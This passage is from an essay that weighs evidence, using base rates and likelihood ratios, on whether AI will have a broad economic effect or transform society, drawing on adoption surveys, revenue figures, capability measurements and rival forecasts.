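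The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the estimate unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. A probability of 50% corresponds to odds of 1, so moving from a probability of $p$ to 50% requires a ratio of $(1-p)/p$.

| Starting probability | Group behind it | Ratio needed for 50% | Ratio needed for 90% |
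|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25% | All inventions on Wikipedia's timeline | 79 | 711 |
| 5% | Heavily hyped technologies, rough single figure | 19 | 171 |
| 13.67% | Freitas-Groff's weighted mean | 6 | 57 |
| 17.8% | Inventions that looked promising in advance | 5 | 42 |
| 32% | Gartner's top technologies, broad economic effect only | 2 | 19 |

Someone who starts at 1.25% needs evidence about 17 times as strong to reach the same probability as someone who starts at 17.8%. Two people can therefore agree on everything AI has done so far and still arrive at very different probabilities.

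Arguments for AI usually cover only the top half of the ratio. They point out, for example, that AI is improving rapidly, as we would expect of a technology that was going to transform society. The bottom half, which is how often technologies that fell short showed the same evidence, matters as much. Since the top half can't exceed 1, the ratio can't exceed $1/P(E \mid \text{not } T)$. If one in four technologies that fell short improved just as rapidly, the ratio for rapid improvement is at most 4. Moving the probability from 5% to 50% requires a ratio of 19, so the evidence must have appeared in no more than 1 in 19 of the technologies that fell short.

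Hype should not move the probability at all. The 5% comes from technologies chosen because people hyped them, so hype is as common among the failures as among the successes, and the ratio is 1. Investment is nearly as uninformative, since large sums of money are part of what makes a technology heavily hyped. AI has attracted far more money than 3D printing did, but that is a reason to compare it with other very expensive technologies, such as railways and nuclear power, not to keep the old group and raise the estimate.

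The same evidence can also easily be counted several times. Suppose we assign a likelihood ratio of 3 to each of use, revenue and adoption by companies. Multiplying them gives 27, which raises a probability of 5% to 59%. If all three simply reflect that people want the product, they should count as one piece of evidence with a ratio of 3, which raises the probability only to 14%.

### How widely people use AI

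ChatGPT alone had 400 million weekly users in early 2025, according to *Beyond the AI hype* (2025), a set of answers to common doubts about AI from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. Company use is much harder to measure, because estimates depend on which companies a survey covers and what it counts as use.

In the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0% of employers in a US Census Bureau survey said they had used AI in some part of the business, according to Kent Applied's tabulation, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated about 41% for firms with at least 250 employees.

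Other sources give much higher figures. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September, but that figure covers only businesses whose payments go through the finance company Ramp (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries (*Firm Data on AI*, 2026).

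| Source | Who was counted | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Kent Applied, from Census data | All US employers | 25% |
| Willison, from Census data | US employers with 250 or more staff | 41% |
| Benaich, from Ramp data | US businesses in Ramp's sample | 56% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | 69% |
| Benaich, from a McKinsey survey | Organisations of 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Nearly 90% |

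Even the lowest of these makes it very unlikely that AI will vanish. But ordinary use is only weak evidence that a technology will reach the higher levels of success. Of the 13 technologies that topped Gartner's charts, all four that had a broad economic effect are in ordinary use, but so are eight of the nine that didn't. The likelihood ratio is $1 \div \tfrac{8}{9}$, or about 1.1, which raises the 32% estimate to 35%.

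Use across many industries is better evidence. Of the nine that fell short, perhaps three (business process management suites, private cloud computing and the Internet of Things) spread that widely. That gives a ratio of 3 and raises the estimate to 59%. The ratio is rough because someone who knew the outcomes chose those three. But AI does seem to have spread that widely. In May 2026 the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put use at 40% in the information sector and 34% in finance and insurance, and by October use was 28% in health care and social assistance.

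Mass use of AI should hardly change the estimated probability that it will transform society as a whole. Steam and electricity were widely used, but so are mobile commerce and cloud computing, and neither of those brought a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

The speed of adoption is more unusual. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, which CFG attributes partly to people being able to use it on phones and computers they already owned, whereas electricity required new wiring in every building. That explanation is convincing, but it makes the speed weaker evidence, because many people will try a product they don't end up needing if trying it is free and takes a minute.

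### The Economist's verdict, two years on

*Artificial intelligence is losing hype* reported that 5.1% of American companies were using AI to produce goods and services in August 2024, down from 5.4% earlier that year, and that the shares of Western firms driving AI had fallen 10% in a month. After presenting these figures and its hype-cycle counts, it concluded that "easy come, easy go" was a better guide to AI's future than the hype cycle.

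Part of the apparent fivefold increase, to 25.0% in November 2026, comes from a change in the Census Bureau's question. Willison found that the survey asked about AI in "producing goods or services" until November 2025, and after that about AI in any business function. Since October 2026, because of an executive order, it has asked about "Super Intelligence", which seems to have made little difference to the answers. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share had reached about 10% under the old question by late 2025, and that the broader question raised it to about 18%.

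So use roughly doubled in a little over a year on the question that The Economist quoted. On the broader question, it rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. If use as measured by the old question had grown in the same proportion, it would now be about 14%, nearly three times the 2024 figure.

The magazine estimated that four in ten technologies recover from the trough, so a recovery by AI is not enough to show that the magazine's method failed. But a failure rate of six in ten did not justify a conclusion as strong as "Easy come, easy go."

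The low adoption figure also deserved less weight than it got. According to Linden and Fenn's guide, a technology has reached well under 5% of its potential market when it begins to climb out of the trough, so many technologies that later succeeded must have had similarly low adoption at that stage. Small dips are weak evidence too. In September 2025, a chart by the investment firm Apollo Global Management showed AI use at large companies falling from about 14% to 12%. Willison reran the numbers a year later and found no lasting decline, although the question had changed, so the comparison is not exact.

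The magazine made a bigger mistake in choosing its comparison group, which included narrow technologies such as carbon nanotubes. The 13 technologies that topped Gartner's charts resemble AI more closely, and 12 of them are in ordinary use. The magazine also switched standards of success. Its count measured widespread adoption, but the article ended by asking whether AI had anything to offer the real economy. Rising use of AI has undermined the magazine's verdict on adoption but leaves the economic question open.

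### Revenue, losses and share prices

The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. In 2024, according to CFG, the company expected to take in $3.7 billion for the whole year.

Revenue is better evidence of lasting use than user numbers, because people who pay presumably get something for their money. But OpenAI spent about $2 for every $1 it received. Some of that spending goes toward developing future models, so the company may not be losing money on each answer. Still, demand for a product sold below cost can be misleading, as it was with Concorde. Unlike Concorde, AI is getting much cheaper to run. CFG cites an OpenAI employee's claim that the price of using AI models fell by 99% in 18 months.

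Once user numbers are counted, revenue adds little evidence that AI will transform society as a whole. Cloud computing also earns its sellers a great deal of money without having done so.

Investors became less confident in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq fell 5.5% and closed about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

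Judging by railways, radio and the internet, even a real crash would be weak evidence about AI's long-term importance. With the crash rates assumed earlier (73% for technologies that succeed, and between 40% and 100% for those that fall short), a crash would move the 5% estimate only to between 3.7% and 8.8%. A 12% fall is much smaller than the fall after 2000, and small falls are common whether or not a technology later succeeds.

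The fall may be better evidence about the next few years. If investors stop paying for data centres, AI companies will have less computing power to train and run their models, and progress could slow. Losing that investment would also hurt people who bought shares in October, even if AI later changes every industry.

### What AI can do

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at the research group METR measured the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person, and METR finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. This was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks, and the length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

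AI's most famous achievement came the same day, 20 November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, a model made by Anthropic, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Two organisations that specialise in computer-checked proofs endorsed the proof the next day.

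These results rule out one common reason technologies fall short, which is that they don't work. Machine translation in the 1960s and gene therapy in 1995 had that problem. The results can't rule out that AI will work and still fade, as the Picturephone and Concorde did.

The likelihood ratio for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis should be well short of enormous. No faded technology ever produced such a proof, but any technology looks unique if its achievements are described precisely enough. Concorde faded even though no other technology carried passengers across the Atlantic in three and a half hours. A fair comparison needs a description that other technologies could have met, such as "did something that experts had tried and failed to do for decades". Controlled nuclear fission and supersonic passenger flight arguably meet that description.

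Most of AI's gains are also on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much paid work is more like designing tests or judging arguments than like writing a proof.

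The most direct evidence on society-wide transformation is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough study of this. Its main finding, as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

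Technologies have helped to improve themselves before, as when engineers used machine tools to build better machine tools and computers to design better computers. A doubling of a whole field's pace in about a year is much rarer, but nobody has counted how often it happened among technologies that fell short. If it happened in one in five of them, the likelihood ratio is at most 5. If it happened in one in fifty, the ratio could be as high as 50, and this evidence alone could raise the probability from 5% to more than 70%.

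### What AI has changed so far

AI's measured effects on the economy are still small. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, and nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Tabarrok notes that in the Census Bureau's survey, 95.7% of businesses reported that AI had not changed their employment, a slightly higher share than two years earlier.

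One reason is that many firms use AI only a little. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of the American firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions.

In programming, where AI is heavily used, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that it raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. Presumably the rest of the work, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works, didn't speed up nearly as much.

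These findings are weak evidence against a broad economic effect. Electricity and computers also took decades to raise productivity, so we would expect little measured effect at this stage even from a technology that eventually succeeds. Suppose that 95% of technologies that fall short show little effect after a few years, and that 75% of those that succeed also show little. Finding little effect would then multiply the odds of success by about 0.8.

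The executives expect more over the next three years. On average, they predict AI will raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. Firms have predicted their own adoption well. A Federal Reserve note (2026) reports that over 20% of firms expected to be using AI in the first half of 2026, and about 21% were by June. Predicting effects is harder, as Wise found with forecasts from before the Second World War. But even if the executives are right, a productivity gain of about half a percentage point a year would be welcome but far short of an industrial revolution.

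### Combining the evidence

The starting estimate of 32% for a broad economic effect rises to 59% because AI is in use across many industries, then falls to 53% because of the lack of measured effects. AI's abilities should raise it again, since most of the nine technologies that fell short could do only a narrow range of things. A ratio of 2 for this evidence brings the estimate to about 70%. The ratios are judgements, but the estimate would pass 50% even if their combined effect were much smaller, so the conclusion is fairly robust.

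For society-wide transformation, by contrast, the combined ratio is 4 if we assign a ratio of 5 to AI's effect on its own development, 0.8 to the missing economic effects and close to 1 to everything else. The table applies this ratio to three starting probabilities, along with a sceptic's ratio of 1.5 and an enthusiast's ratio of 20.

| Starting probability | Ratio of 1.5 | Ratio of 4 | Ratio of 20 |
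|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 4% | 17% |
| 5% | 7% | 17% | 51% |
| 18% | 25% | 47% | 81% |

The middle of the table is 17%, but the choice of ratio now matters about as much as the choice of starting point.

### The burden of proof

People often respond to forecasts of a transformed world by saying that such a wild claim needs very good arguments. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky takes this response seriously and asks how high the burden of proof is. He uses the central estimates from Davidson's report on AGI as one starting point. Karnofsky was co-head of Open Philanthropy, which published the report.

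| By | Davidson's estimate | Karnofsky's own estimate | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | More than 10% | At least 1.3 |
| 2060 | 13% | About 50% | 6.7 |
| 2100 | 20% | About two-thirds | 8 |

The ratios, which Karnofsky doesn't calculate, support the claim that the burden of proof isn't enormous, but only from that starting point. Davidson's figures concern the arrival of a machine. A forecaster who starts instead from the 5% rate at which heavily hyped technologies transform society needs a ratio of 38 to reach two-thirds. Karnofsky also considers a much lower starting point. If this century is one of many thousands, the chance that it is the most important one is tiny. He replies that this century is clearly unusual, because the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history.

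Another objection is that enthusiasts have always said transformative AI was close. Karnofsky answers that this happened mainly between 1956 and 1973, and that the boom of the 1980s was about expert systems with narrow commercial uses. If so, sceptics can cite fewer failed predictions of transformation than they think. But one failed wave is also too short a record to reassure anyone. With no successes in one case, the Beta(0.5, 0.5) formula gives a 25% chance of success, and nearly all of that comes from the prior.

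### Whether this boom is different

CFG argues that AI differs from virtual reality, NFTs and other disappointments in four main ways. AI produces intellectual work, whereas steam and electricity multiplied physical strength. It can help improve itself. The same model can move from legal briefs to research without a redesign. And it reaches users through devices they already have.

Of these, adaptability is probably the best evidence that AI will have a broad economic effect. RFID also looked broadly useful early on, but most of its uses were only promised, whereas a single AI model can already write software and help with a proof. The contrast between mental and physical work is less useful, because expert systems did intellectual work in the 1980s and still ended up in niches.

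CFG doesn't deny that there is a bubble. Its longer companion report, *Beyond the AI Hype*, finds inflated valuations and widespread "AI washing", in which companies claim a connection with AI that they barely have. The report defines transformative impact as radical changes in welfare, wealth or power, a standard somewhere between a broad economic effect and a second Industrial Revolution. Someone could accept all its evidence and still doubt that AI will bring a second Industrial Revolution.

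Critics see AI being promoted in the same way as earlier hyped technologies. Widder and Hicks, in *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate*, argue that calling a technology inevitable is a way of selling it. Companies rebuild their routines around it, and then even a poor product is hard to remove. This is a good reason to discount adoption figures, since some firms buy AI for fear of being left behind.

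As evidence that AI will fail, though, the pattern has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Widder and Hicks themselves point out that promoters treated railways, electricity and computers in the same way. Part of their case is also out of date. In 2024 they quoted an investment firm's question about where all the revenue was, and OpenAI alone now takes in $10 billion a quarter. Their concern about costs that exceed revenue still applies.

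Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "AI" has been a marketing term since the 1950s and lumps together unrelated technologies, such as chess programs, face matching and chatbots. If she is right, a success in predicting the shapes of proteins shouldn't raise anyone's estimate for chatbots. That is a fair warning against adding up every achievement labelled AI. It has less force for today's large language models, because one of them, Claude, writes software, answers customers' questions and has contributed to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

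### Whether institutions set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects. In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. They treat such bottlenecks as problems to work on, for instance by speeding up drug testing, and criticise people who want to preserve existing institutions for their own sake.

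*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor, counted electricity and the internet as both transformative and "normal". Their confidence that AI will be transformative therefore applies to roughly the middle level of success, which the evidence above already makes about 70% likely. On their view, the economic effects should still be small at this stage, so a ratio of 0.8 may be too harsh.

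Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets the same autumn's evidence very differently. She calculates that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Hospitals and regulators might then have to deal with AI far more capable than people before adjusting to today's systems. Kapoor and colleagues reply that most measures of self-improvement use tasks with easily checked answers. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

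This disagreement is partly testable. If agents start to produce research that reviewers accept, Cotra's extrapolation becomes more plausible, at least for AI companies, which can change their own routines quickly. It would still be unclear how fast everyone else could use the results. For example, even an excellent new drug has to go through trials, unless governments change the rules.

### Rival views of history

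Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the dispute is mostly philosophical. They distinguish "transformationalists", who think AI will profoundly change society, from "skeptics". Strong transformationalists consider the change inevitable, while weak ones consider it likely. Weak skeptics make long-term forecasts but expect slower growth, and strong skeptics doubt that anyone can make such forecasts.

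According to Fisher and Severini, science can't settle the three questions that divide the camps: whether a machine can be intelligent and whether we would know; how far ahead it makes sense to predict technology; and whether progress will accelerate, continue steadily or level off. They think the heavier burden falls on strong transformationalists, who need favourable answers to all three.

The question about the path of progress shows how people can draw opposite conclusions from the same data. Ray Kurzweil sees technology as a whole growing exponentially. Theodore Modis, who has spent decades fitting curves to growth, thinks Kurzweil is looking at the middle of an S-curve. An S-curve with ceiling $L$ and midpoint $t_0$ has the formula

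$$y(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}} \approx L\,e^{k(t - t_0)} \quad \text{well before } t_0.$$

A logistic curve is almost identical to exponential growth early on, with a doubling time of $\ln 2 / k$ that depends on the growth rate $k$ but not on the ceiling. We would therefore be nearly as likely to see METR's doubling time of 3.6 months if progress were going to level off in 2028 as if it were going to continue for decades. That makes the doubling time weak evidence about where progress will stop, although it is strong evidence about what AI can do now and will probably do next year.

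Still, Fisher and Severini seem too pessimistic about what evidence can settle. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to stabilise at about 72% of the population. Fisher and Severini report that internet use is now around 92% in the United States and still rising. Modis had called the forecast notional, but it included a number, so anyone could later see that it was too low.
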